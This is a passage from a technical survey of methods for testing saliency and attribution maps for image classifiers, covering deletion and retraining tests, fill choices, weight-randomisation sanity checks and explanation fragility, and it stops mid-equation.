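| Ranking | Removed before an error, highest first | Removed before an error, lowest first | Same top superpixel as LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 40.5% | 40.5% | – |
| Gradient times input | 21.6% | 64.1% | 23% |
| Plain gradient | 19.4% | 66.2% | 28% |
| Final-layer activations | 17.7% | 66.3% | 28% |
| LIME, 50 samples | 15.8% | 68.8% | 49% |
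| Guided backpropagation | 14.9% | 72.0% | 44% |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 8.8% | 80.9% | – |

Ranking superpixels by plain gradients halved the number that had to be removed, compared with random order, so the gradients contain some information about what the network's score depends on. This is less impressive beside the result for final-layer activations, which did slightly better even though they come from the forward pass alone and are the same for every class. Activations also did better on VGG16 (12.6% against 14.2%), but worse on C3D, a network for video clips (20.9% against 15.0%). When a photograph has one main object, a map that only locates the object can pass this test without showing anything specific to the class.

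LIME's lead also needs careful interpretation. LIME gets its weights by blanking out superpixels, much as the test does, so the test favors it. But LIME was fitted to estimate what happens when a region disappears, so its lead is still relevant to a user who wants to know that.

Random variation in LIME explains only part of the disagreement over the top superpixel. LIME with 500 samples chose the same superpixel as LIME with 1,000 samples for 81% of images, while plain gradients did so for 28%. For about 40% of images, LIME's first choice wasn't even among the top five superpixels by plain gradient.

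### Why sums did better in one study and means in another

Two years later, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, switched to means. Their method runs guided backpropagation from the class score and keeps the largest absolute value of the three colour channels at each pixel. It then divides the picture into about 300 SLIC superpixels and gives each one the mean of these values over its pixels. They also tried drawing the superpixels in two other ways. One adds the guided-backpropagation map to the colours and positions that SLIC normally uses. The other replaces the colours with the map, so that boundaries follow changes in the map.

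In 2019, the same group had preferred sums. A likely reason is that the two tests measure the amount removed differently. The 2019 test counts superpixels, so removing a huge one counts the same as removing a tiny one. The test in *SWAG* removes 1,792 pixels (1/28 of the picture) at each step, so removing a huge superpixel takes several steps.

Suppose that removing superpixel A, with 1,000 pixels, lowers the score by 0.5, and removing superpixel B, with 100 pixels, lowers it by 0.3. If the amount removed is measured in superpixels, A should go first. If it is measured in pixels, B should go first, because removing B lowers the score by 0.003 per pixel, compared with 0.0005 for A. Ranking by sums therefore suits tests that measure removal in superpixels, and ranking by means suits tests that measure it in pixels.

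Comparing against LIME also favours sums, because LIME's weight estimates the effect of blanking a whole superpixel, and that effect tends to grow with area. Sums and means rank equal-sized regions the same way, so the choice between them can matter more with Quickshift, whose superpixels differ greatly in size, than with SLIC, whose superpixels are fairly even. The 2019 comparison doesn't include a ranking by area alone, so it is unclear how much of the success of sums came from removing the biggest regions first.

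### What plain gradients contribute

The deletion test in *SWAG* sets pixels to zero, records the class probability at each step and averages the results over the ImageNet validation set. Lower scores are better. Hartley and colleagues also weighted the same superpixels with other pixel values as a control.

| Ranking | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a random point | 0.274 | 0.303 |
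| Distance from the centre of the picture | 0.153 | 0.177 |
| Superpixels weighted by random noise | 0.170 | 0.210 |
| Superpixels weighted by Sobel edges | 0.154 | 0.188 |
| Superpixels weighted by plain gradients | 0.134 | 0.190 |
| Superpixels weighted by guided backpropagation (SWAG) | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| SWAG, superpixels drawn from the guided map | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Guided backpropagation, single pixels | 0.051 | 0.074 |
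| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 |

The plain-gradient row matters most for anyone who averages true gradients over regions, and its result on ResNet50 is poor. Averaged gradients scored 0.190, slightly worse than the 0.188 for Sobel edges, which come from a fixed filter for sharp changes in brightness and don't use the network. Removing a growing disc from the middle of the picture did better still, at 0.177, even though the disc is the same for every picture. On VGG16, plain gradients beat both the edges and the disc.

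SWAG's good scores therefore depend on guided backpropagation and can't be credited to averaging gradients in general. Guided backpropagation isn't a true gradient, and its maps change surprisingly little when the network's weights are randomised (the next section covers those tests). The control covers only absolute values, however. Averaging absolute values doesn't cancel static, as the earlier calculation showed, so signed means might have done better or worse.

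Two of the rankings in the table use no information about the network or the object, yet on ResNet50 noise-weighted superpixels scored 0.210 and distance from a random point scored 0.303. Noise removes small patches scattered all over the picture, which lowers the network's score quickly whatever the patches contain, while the other ranking removes one growing disc and leaves the rest intact. This difference in shape accounts for the gap of 0.093, which is slightly larger than the 0.091 between noise and guided backpropagation on the same superpixels.

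That probably explains part of the excellent score for single pixels. It may also explain why the deletion score kept improving as Hartley and colleagues increased the number of superpixels. Smaller superpixels are more precise, but they also allow more scattered removal. The method got worse at locating the labelled object beyond 200 to 300 superpixels, so they chose 300 as a compromise.

Superpixel boundaries also had a large effect. LIME's score on ResNet50 improved from 0.126 with 50 ordinary SLIC superpixels to 0.099 with 50 superpixels drawn from the guided-backpropagation map, nearly as good as the best version of SWAG. On photographs of dog breeds, LIME with its usual superpixels beat SWAG on ResNet50, scoring 0.107 against SWAG's 0.123. Hartley and colleagues suspect that LIME's regions matched whole heads, while SWAG's tended to pick out eyes and mouths.

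On one graphics card, SWAG took 0.18 seconds per picture for ResNet50, compared with 0.03 for Grad-CAM, 4.8 for LIME, 17.5 for RISE and 30.6 for XRAI.

### Restoring regions to a blurred picture

XRAI also grew out of a kind of removal test. Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed, as a minimum standard, that if setting a pixel to zero changes the output by $\Delta y$, the pixel's attribution should be at least $\epsilon\,\Delta y$ for some small positive $\epsilon$. Single pixels can fail this standard in their two-pixel functions, described earlier. Moving either pixel well away from the peak reverses the prediction, yet integrated gradients sometimes give one of them zero, because the result depends on the function's random variation between the baseline and the peak. A region that contains both pixels meets the standard.

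As described earlier, XRAI repeatedly adds the segment with the highest gain to its selection, and the segments can overlap. If $M$ is the area selected so far and $A_i$ the attribution of pixel $i$, the gain of segment $s$ is

$$g_s=\frac{1}{|s\setminus M|}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M}A_i$$

This is the mean attribution of the pixels that the segment would add. If 150 of a segment's 200 pixels are already in the selection, only the other 50 count. The published results use a variant that averages over the whole enlarged selection, though Kapishnikov and colleagues mention that the formula above can do better. The ranking is the order in which segments join the selection.

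The test of the ranking starts with a blurred copy of the picture and sharpens the most important areas first. Blurring avoids the hard edges of a black patch, and the result looks like a photograph with part of the scene in focus. Two curves plot the network's performance against the amount of information restored, measured as the compressed file size divided by the original's. One curve shows the class probability relative to its original value, and the other shows accuracy. The areas under the curves were as follows (higher is better).

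| Ranking | ResNet50, probability | ResNet50, accuracy | Inception, probability | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edges | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |
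| Random | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

Grad-CAM leads on the probability curve for ResNet50, and XRAI's lead in accuracy on that network is only 0.001, although Kapishnikov and colleagues describe XRAI as outperforming all the other methods. Plain gradients, which rank single pixels in this test, beat edges in three columns and lose to them in the accuracy column for ResNet50. Gradient times input does worse than random on ResNet50.

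XRAI scores 0.749 against 0.575 for integrated gradients, but part of this gap may come from measuring restored information by file size. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size because they thought that counting pixels would unfairly penalise coherent regions. Their argument is reasonable, but scattered pixels compress badly, so a grainy map restores less of the image than a regional map does at the same file size. Testing XRAI's segments in random order would have shown how much their shapes alone contributed to the score.

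XRAI also did well at locating objects. Kapishnikov and colleagues used ImageNet pictures with outlined objects and measured how well each map separated object pixels from background pixels, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and 1 is perfect. XRAI scored 0.836, Grad-CAM 0.742 and integrated gradients with both baselines 0.729. Some of that lead probably comes from the segmentation algorithm, which tends to follow the outlines of objects whatever the network does. Also, if a network recognises fireboats by the harbour behind them, a faithful map should highlight the harbour and therefore score poorly on this test.

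### Pictures unlike anything in the training data

A picture with a large region blacked out is unlike the pictures the network was trained on. If the score falls, the region's content may have mattered, or the network may just handle unfamiliar pictures badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this problem is. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.5%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost percentage points, so the remaining 10% of pixels still held most of the information needed to name the class.

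This undermines the deletion test for some questions but not others. Somebody who asks how a deployed network will respond to a damaged camera can take the fall to 0.5% at face value. But the fall is only weak evidence of which removed pixels the network had relied on in the intact picture.

The choice of fill value is another problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared fills such as zeros, the mean colour, noise, shuffled pixels and local averages, using more than 15 attribution methods and 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed greatly from one fill to the next, on both ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

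Picard and colleagues show that even for a linear score, which pixels matter most depends on how the test alters them. If the weights are $w_i$, setting a pixel to zero changes the score by $-w_ix_i$, while adding noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 changes it by $w_i/2$ on average. Suppose one pixel has weight 2 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Zeroing them lowers the score by 0.2 and 0.9 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. Adding noise raises it by 1.0 and 0.5 on average, which makes the first matter more. They prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion are optimal for linear scores with a zero fill, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal with added noise. A researcher could therefore determine which method scores best by choosing the fill.

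Insertion gave much more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues don't think this makes it trustworthy. Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of fill, and methods get 80% of their insertion score from pictures far from anything in the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score comes from pictures still fairly close to that data. Insertion may therefore reward whichever method makes the picture resemble the training data soonest. That would help regional maps, which restore whole areas at once.

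No fill they tested removed information well without producing unfamiliar pictures, and filling the hole with plausible content from an inpainting model didn't solve the problem either. With most fills, the network made a confident prediction even when the whole picture was fill. They propose computing a separate fill for each network, an image optimised to bring the features in its second-to-last layer to zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping the pictures familiar.

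### Retraining after every removal

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid testing a network on altered pictures unlike those it was trained on. They compute an attribution map for every training and test picture and replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. Repeating this five times at each level shows how much the accuracy varies by chance. If the maps found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

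Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on ImageNet, food pictures and bird pictures, at every level of removal. They did no better than Sobel edges either. Squaring the values, which drops their signs, lifted all three slightly above random. Two methods that average over noisy copies of the picture did clearly best, one using the mean of the squared gradients and the other the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best methods tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered widely over the picture.

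ROAR tests newly trained networks rather than the one that produced the map. Suppose the original network recognises fireboats only by their hulls, and the map correctly marks the hulls. The new networks are trained on images without the hulls, so they learn to use the water spout, and their accuracy stays high. ROAR would then give the map a poor score even though it was correct. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, and they look for a sudden drop when more of the image is removed.

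In their own demonstration, they generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and a random disturbance that affected all 16. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they regard as the test wrongly approving the worst possible ranking. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features. But a linear model will generally use the uninformative features to subtract the shared disturbance, just as the white card helped with the mole in the earlier example, so removing them does harm that model. Retraining therefore correctly identifies which features are informative about the label, but can be misleading about which ones the original model depends on.

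Hartley and colleagues used ROAR to test SWAG with ResNet50 on two image sets, one of 200 bird species and one of 120 dog breeds. Each method needed 30 trained networks per image set, so they left out RISE and XRAI, which were too slow. The figures are areas under the accuracy curve, and lower is better.

| Ranking | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 0.284 | 0.393 |
| Guided backpropagation, single pixels | 0.231 | 0.435 |
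| Grad-CAM | 0.219 | 0.344 |
| LIME | 0.210 | 0.364 |
| SWAG | 0.173 | 0.320 |

Guided backpropagation with single pixels had the best deletion score, but here it does worse than every regional method. For dogs, it does worse even than the disc in the middle of the picture. Averaging the same pixel values over superpixels moves them from among the worst to among the best. Hartley and colleagues conclude that the single-pixel maps mark important places, but so precisely that removing the marked pixels leaves some of the informative content in the image.

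This is the best result for regional averaging in any removal test, but it needs a closer look because the shape of the removed area affects ROAR as well.

### How the shape of the hole affects the result

If half the pixels of a wing are removed at scattered points, a retrained network can work out most of them from their neighbours. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from bird pictures at random. One removed single pixels, and the other removed one rectangle of the same total area. With half the picture gone, the retrained networks were 71.0% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% accurate when they formed a rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%.

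So removing scattered pixels scores better in the deletion test, while removing solid regions scores better in ROAR. This difference is enough to reverse the ranking of guided backpropagation and SWAG between the two tests, even if neither method is better at finding what the network uses.

Song and colleagues then took ordinary attribution maps and either blurred them or replaced each value with the largest value nearby. Across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the local maximum improved it in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found the same on CIFAR-10, where smoothing alone made one method's maps score as well as Grad-CAM's. In that experiment, networks retrained after the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation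 or integrated gradients were removed kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blur doesn't consult the network. Song and colleagues prove this with a standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality. For a fixed picture, let $Z$ stand for the network and the explanation method, $A$ for the map, and $\tilde A$ for the processed map. The information that the maps contain about $Z$ then obeys

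$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

where $X$ is the picture. Their proof also covers processing that uses the picture, so it applies to averaging over superpixels. A SWAG map can't contain more information about the network than the guided-backpropagation map it came from.

They also give an example in which maps that don't depend on the network get a perfect ROAR result. Suppose the label always equals the first of two pixels. Depending on the network, half of the maps mark the first pixel as important and half mark the second. Removing the marked pixel then leaves the label readable in half of the cases. If every map instead marks the first pixel, regardless of the network, removal always makes the label unreadable and the ROAR result is perfect.

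SWAG's improvement may still be real. Averaging adds no information, but the mean of ten noisy measurements is a better estimate than any single one. SWAG also beat the solid disc in the centre on both sets of pictures, so a solid shape alone isn't enough to match it. But SWAG's evaluation lacks the control that Hartley and colleagues ran for deletion, in which the same superpixels are weighted by noise or by edges. Without it, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better scores and how much from solid holes.

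The shape of the removed region can also reveal what the picture shows. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks that showed which pixels a method had marked for removal. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full pictures. If a map traces a horse perfectly, removing the marked pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognise, and ROAR then gives the map a worse score because it traced the horse accurately.

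This can also happen without retraining. In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) removed the least important superpixels first, so that a good ranking would keep the score high for as long as possible. They also used a greedy search to look for the best removal order. For a picture of a bird, the search removed the bird first, leaving a bird-shaped hole in the background that the network still recognised as a bird.

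Superpixels follow the outlines of objects, so removing them can easily leave such silhouettes. In ROAR this should count against regional maps, while the solid holes count in their favour. It is not known how large either effect is for SWAG.

Boubekki and colleagues also found that averaging doesn't always help. On 1,000 small pictures with a ResNet18, averaging over SLIC superpixels lowered the score of integrated gradients from 47.7 to 42.1, where higher is better. With superpixels drawn from the network's own internal activations, the score was 46.9. SLIC raised the score from 25.1 to 69.3 for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the network's output score backwards through the layers by fixed rules. The greedy search reached 87.8 with SLIC, but as its result on the bird shows, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

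### Filling the hole less visibly

Rong and colleagues designed a test called ROAD ("remove and debias") to make the holes harder to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When several neighbouring pixels are missing, the program solves their equations together and then adds a little noise. A large missing region becomes a smooth blend of the colours around its border.

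They compared eight variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on CIFAR-10. With the usual constant fill, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave almost uncorrelated rankings (rank correlation −0.01). One method ranked last in the first test and best in the second. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

The new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the constant fill. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33, and it meant the test used the network being explained rather than a different one.

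Solid shapes still have an advantage under ROAD. When Song and colleagues repeated their 81 comparisons with ROAD, blurring improved the result in 78 and taking the local maximum improved it in 76. Using ROAD to compare regional averages with single pixels therefore requires a control with the same regions in random order.

### Removal tests on transformers and larger models

The removal tests of SWAG and XRAI all used convolutional networks. Researchers now run deletion and insertion tests on much larger models. *Saliency-R1* (2026), for example, applies them to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gives text answers to questions about pictures. The tests remove or restore 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels and measure the change in the log-probability of the model's own answer.

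Removal may be a little cleaner with transformers because they work on patches, which makes it clearer what removing a piece of the input means, as earlier work cited by Picard and colleagues argues. But the choice of fill still changes which method scores best in Picard and colleagues' results for the vision transformer.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out a further difficulty in comparing two models. Suppose two networks classify a picture correctly, one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.60. If both lose the same fraction of their confidence at every step of a deletion test, the areas under their curves differ by a factor of 1.65, even though their pixel rankings are equally good. The paper normalises the curves before comparing them.

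More seriously for averaged gradients, regions seem to interact more in larger models. Chen and colleagues report that the interactions between regions become more complex as models get more parameters and more pre-training, and also when the model's prediction is wrong, and that this makes traditional attribution methods less effective. Their own method builds up a set of regions step by step. With $S$ for the regions chosen so far and $F$ for a measure of how well a set of regions supports the prediction, region $\alpha$ has a gain of

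$$F(S\cup\{\alpha\})-F(S)$$

In the earlier example of a network that needs only the hull or the spout, adding the hull raises the score by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if the spout is already there. A single average per region can't represent this difference. On eight large models, including CLIP, the search improved insertion scores by an average of 36.3% and deletion scores by an average of 39.6% over the best earlier methods.

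Some improvement is unsurprising, since the search rewards sets of regions that give the model high confidence, which is close to what insertion measures. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce attribution maps by optimising the deletion and insertion scores directly. Such a map may suit a user who wants to know which pixels to black out to lower the model's score. But the training will also favour silhouettes, scattered damage and quirks of the chosen fill wherever they improve the result, so the map's deletion score isn't independent evidence that it shows what the model uses in the intact picture.

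## Tests that randomise the network or alter the image

SWAG's good deletion scores come from guided backpropagation, but a map can pick out the object in a photograph without showing how the network arrived at its score. To check for this, researchers randomise the network's learned weights and recompute the map for the same photograph. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

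### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on small networks for handwritten digits and clothing. They replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then those of the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

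After each step, they compared the new map with the original on four measures: the rank correlation of the pixel values, the rank correlation of their absolute values, SSIM, and the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise. The average of each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised. In the original results, guided backpropagation maps didn't change even with every layer randomised, but this was partly wrong. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were random. The results were right that randomising the later layers, which turn features into a score, hardly affects the guided map.

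In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new images. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave very different maps for this network than for one trained on the true labels. The guided map changed too, but it still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a person could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

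They also show an example with a regression score, from a network that estimates a child's age in months from an X-ray. The guided maps from the trained network and from one with random weights are virtually indistinguishable. (The bug may have affected this pair as well, since the early layers were random too.)

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later reran the tests and reached the same main conclusion. Every method it tested that left the backward pass unmodified gave different output when the weights were randomised.

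### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a network with random weights. Their simplest network has one layer of small filters, a ReLU after each filter, and a final layer that adds up the results with weights $V$. Take one small patch $y$ of the image. Filter $w_i$ sends a signal back to the patch only if its ReLU is on, meaning that $w_i\cdot y>0$. The patch therefore receives

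$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_i)\,w_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot y>0]$$

where $h(V_i)=V_i$ for the plain gradient and $h(V_i)=\max(V_i,0)$ for guided backpropagation.

The filters that are on all point at least slightly in the direction of the patch, so their average looks like the patch. With the plain gradient, each is multiplied by a weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, and the copies cancel into noise. Guided backpropagation throws the negative weights away, so the copies add up. If all weights are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the sum for guided backpropagation approaches

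$$\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

as the number of filters grows. This is the patch itself, apart from its overall contrast. Do the same for every patch and the image reappears, whichever class the user asked about.

Filter size matters because it doesn't take many small filters to reproduce a small patch. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, the guided map shows a recognisable cat. The map shows noise when the random network has no local filters and each of its 4,096 units takes the whole image as input.

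Training changes this somewhat. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, so patches without those patterns drop out of the guided map and much of the background disappears. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and left the final dense layers random. The guided map was almost the same as in the fully trained network. The map therefore reflects which patches get through the convolutional layers, and hardly at all how the dense layers use them to compute the score.

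Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in several other modified backward passes, including common variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. For some of these they have a proof. The backward pass multiplies a signal by one matrix per layer, and if none of the matrices has negative entries, a long product of them generally sends every signal in nearly the same direction. For example, let every layer multiply by

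$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and start from two completely different signals, (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one layer they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.80. After two layers the similarity is 0.976, and after three it is 0.997. Whatever distinguished the two classes at the top has almost gone. If the upper 1 were −1, the two signals would stay at right angles through any number of layers. The plain gradient uses matrices with entries of both signs, and it doesn't converge in this way.

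The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose matrices also contain negative entries, but Sixt and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They fed pairs of random signals into the backward pass, and guided backpropagation aligned the two signals to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

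### What is left of the removal results

Pooling can't repair this. If the guided maps for two classes are the same, every pooling rule gives the same regional ranking for both.

SWAG can still do well in removal tests because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, ImageNet pictures contain a single class of object, so a map that ignores the class still finds the right object. The removal results fit this explanation, since ranking superpixels by final-layer activations, which don't depend on the class either, did about as well as plain gradients. A high SWAG score is decent evidence that the convolutional layers respond to a region, but weak evidence that the region supports "fireboat" rather than "ferry". The evidence may be weaker still for a score such as age, where the last layers determine whether a feature raises or lowers the estimate.

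Anyone who uses pooled guided maps can check this with little computation by ranking the regions again for a class that is clearly not in the picture. If the ranking barely changes, it doesn't explain the class score. The same check is worth doing for layer-wise relevance propagation, which gained a lot from superpixels in the tests of Boubekki, Fadel and Mair.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

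When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and people could still make out the bird in the picture, because both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value. Suppose a network has learned nothing, and its gradients at two pixels are independent Gaussian noise of equal strength. If one pixel has the value 0.9 and the other 0.1, the brighter pixel has the larger absolute product 93% of the time.

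Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, replied to an earlier version of this work. They print the sum of the integrated gradients under each map, which is roughly the difference in logit between the digit and a black image. Rescaling a map for display loses this number. Adebayo and colleagues accept this, but contend that it doesn't affect how people perceive the maps. Regional scores should keep the signs, because signed sums of integrated gradients retain the information that changed with the weights, while means of their absolute values can mostly reflect how far each region is from the baseline colour.

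A more basic objection is that a map of pure noise, drawn afresh each time, passes the test perfectly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using the test to rank methods. Randomising from the top also leaves the trained lower layers in place, so channels that were strongly active before remain so and still tend to contribute most to the output. A faithful map should then keep some of its original shape, so a method whose map changes completely isn't necessarily better.

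The choice of pictures also affects the test results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, treat the task as a confounder because it influences both the trained network and the map. If the task is to name the one object in the picture, and that object has the strongest edges, then a random network that responds to edges and a trained one that responds to the object will give similar maps, partly because of the task. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failed test doesn't show that a method ignores the weights in general. This is fair, but the case against guided backpropagation still stands, because Nie and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the task.

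Recent papers still use the test but make more modest claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the random network as the null hypothesis of a statistical test and calls passing it a low bar. It also suggests other comparisons, such as with partly trained networks. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and used the result only as a complementary check. Explanations from its own variant of layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00, compared with 0.19 to 0.42 for the plain gradient. For transformers, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* found low similarity after randomisation, but it tested patch maps built into a modified architecture, not gradients.

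### Running the test on regions

Regional scores need their own version of the test. Two pooled maps of the same picture share segment outlines, which raises their SSIM whatever the scores are, so it is better to compare the two rankings of segments by score. With 30 segments, the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so a single picture gives only weak evidence and the analyst has to average over many.

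Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that XRAI depends on the weights because integrated gradients do, but the second doesn't guarantee the first. If one network uses only the left half of a region and another only the right half, their pixel maps differ completely, but the regional sums can be equal. They also trained a network on random labels. Its integrated gradients with black and white baselines looked random, while those of the properly trained network marked the digit. This is encouraging, but they compared the pixel maps by eye, before any pooling.

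Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025), in *LAYER*, ran the weight-randomisation test on regions, though with occlusion instead of gradients. Their network detects a form of back pain in three-dimensional ultrasound, and they score each of six tissue layers by how much the logit changes when they mask it. With random weights, the average score fell from 0.125 to 0.0000845, about 1,500-fold. They take this as evidence that the scores reflect what the network learned. But a random network's output may barely respond to anything, which would shrink all the scores together. The ranking of the six layers' scores under random weights would be more informative than the size of those scores.

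### Adding a constant to every pixel

The randomisation tests change the network and look for a change in the map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, did the opposite: they changed the representation of the image in a way that makes no difference to the network's output, and looked for a map that stays the same. They add a constant $m$ to every input and correct for it in the first layer. A first-layer unit that computed $w\cdot x+b$ now computes

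$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

so the two networks give the same score for every picture. They also have the same weights, hence the same input gradient.

Suppose a network's score is $0.5a+b$, where $a=0.9$ and $b=0.6$ are the average brightnesses of regions A and B. A second network receives the same pictures with 0.5 subtracted from every pixel, as happens when preprocessing centres the values on zero.

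| Regional score | A and B, pixels from 0 to 1 | A and B, pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.45, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.45, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.45, 0.6 | 0.45, 0.6 |

The plain gradient passes, but gradient times input fails, with its top region changing from B to A even though the scoring hasn't changed. Integrated gradients pass if the baseline is the same picture in both versions. They fail if the baseline is the number zero, which is black in one version and mid-grey in the other. Averaging over a region doesn't change these results, because the shift adds the same multiple of the gradient at every pixel.

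Guided backpropagation also passes this test because the weights and the active ReLUs are the same in both networks. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a method explains the class. It detects a different error, which the analyst can easily avoid by choosing the baseline as a colour and converting it into the network's units.

### Invisible changes that rearrange the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, altered photographs so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. The predicted class stayed the same, but the attribution map highlighted other parts of the picture. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, used similar alterations to make the map resemble a target they chose, while the network's output stayed nearly constant.

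The explanation is curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, a small change $\delta$ to the image has two effects:

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,\qquad g(x+\delta)-g(x)\approx H\delta$$

An attacker looks for a $\delta$ that makes the first small and the second large. (In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the jumps in the gradient play the same role.)

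Bhusal and colleagues turn this into a bound for a model with a single unit, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is now the unit's activation function:

$$\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert\le \max|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

Flatter activation functions and smaller weights therefore give steadier gradients. But in this model the gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so changing the image can rescale the map or flip its sign but cannot move importance from one region to another. The rearrangements in the attacks require at least two units with different weights.

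### Does averaging over regions protect the ranking?

Not in general. Let $u$ and $v$ be the average brightnesses of two equally large regions, with $v$ measured from mid-grey, and let the score be

$$f=u+50v^2$$

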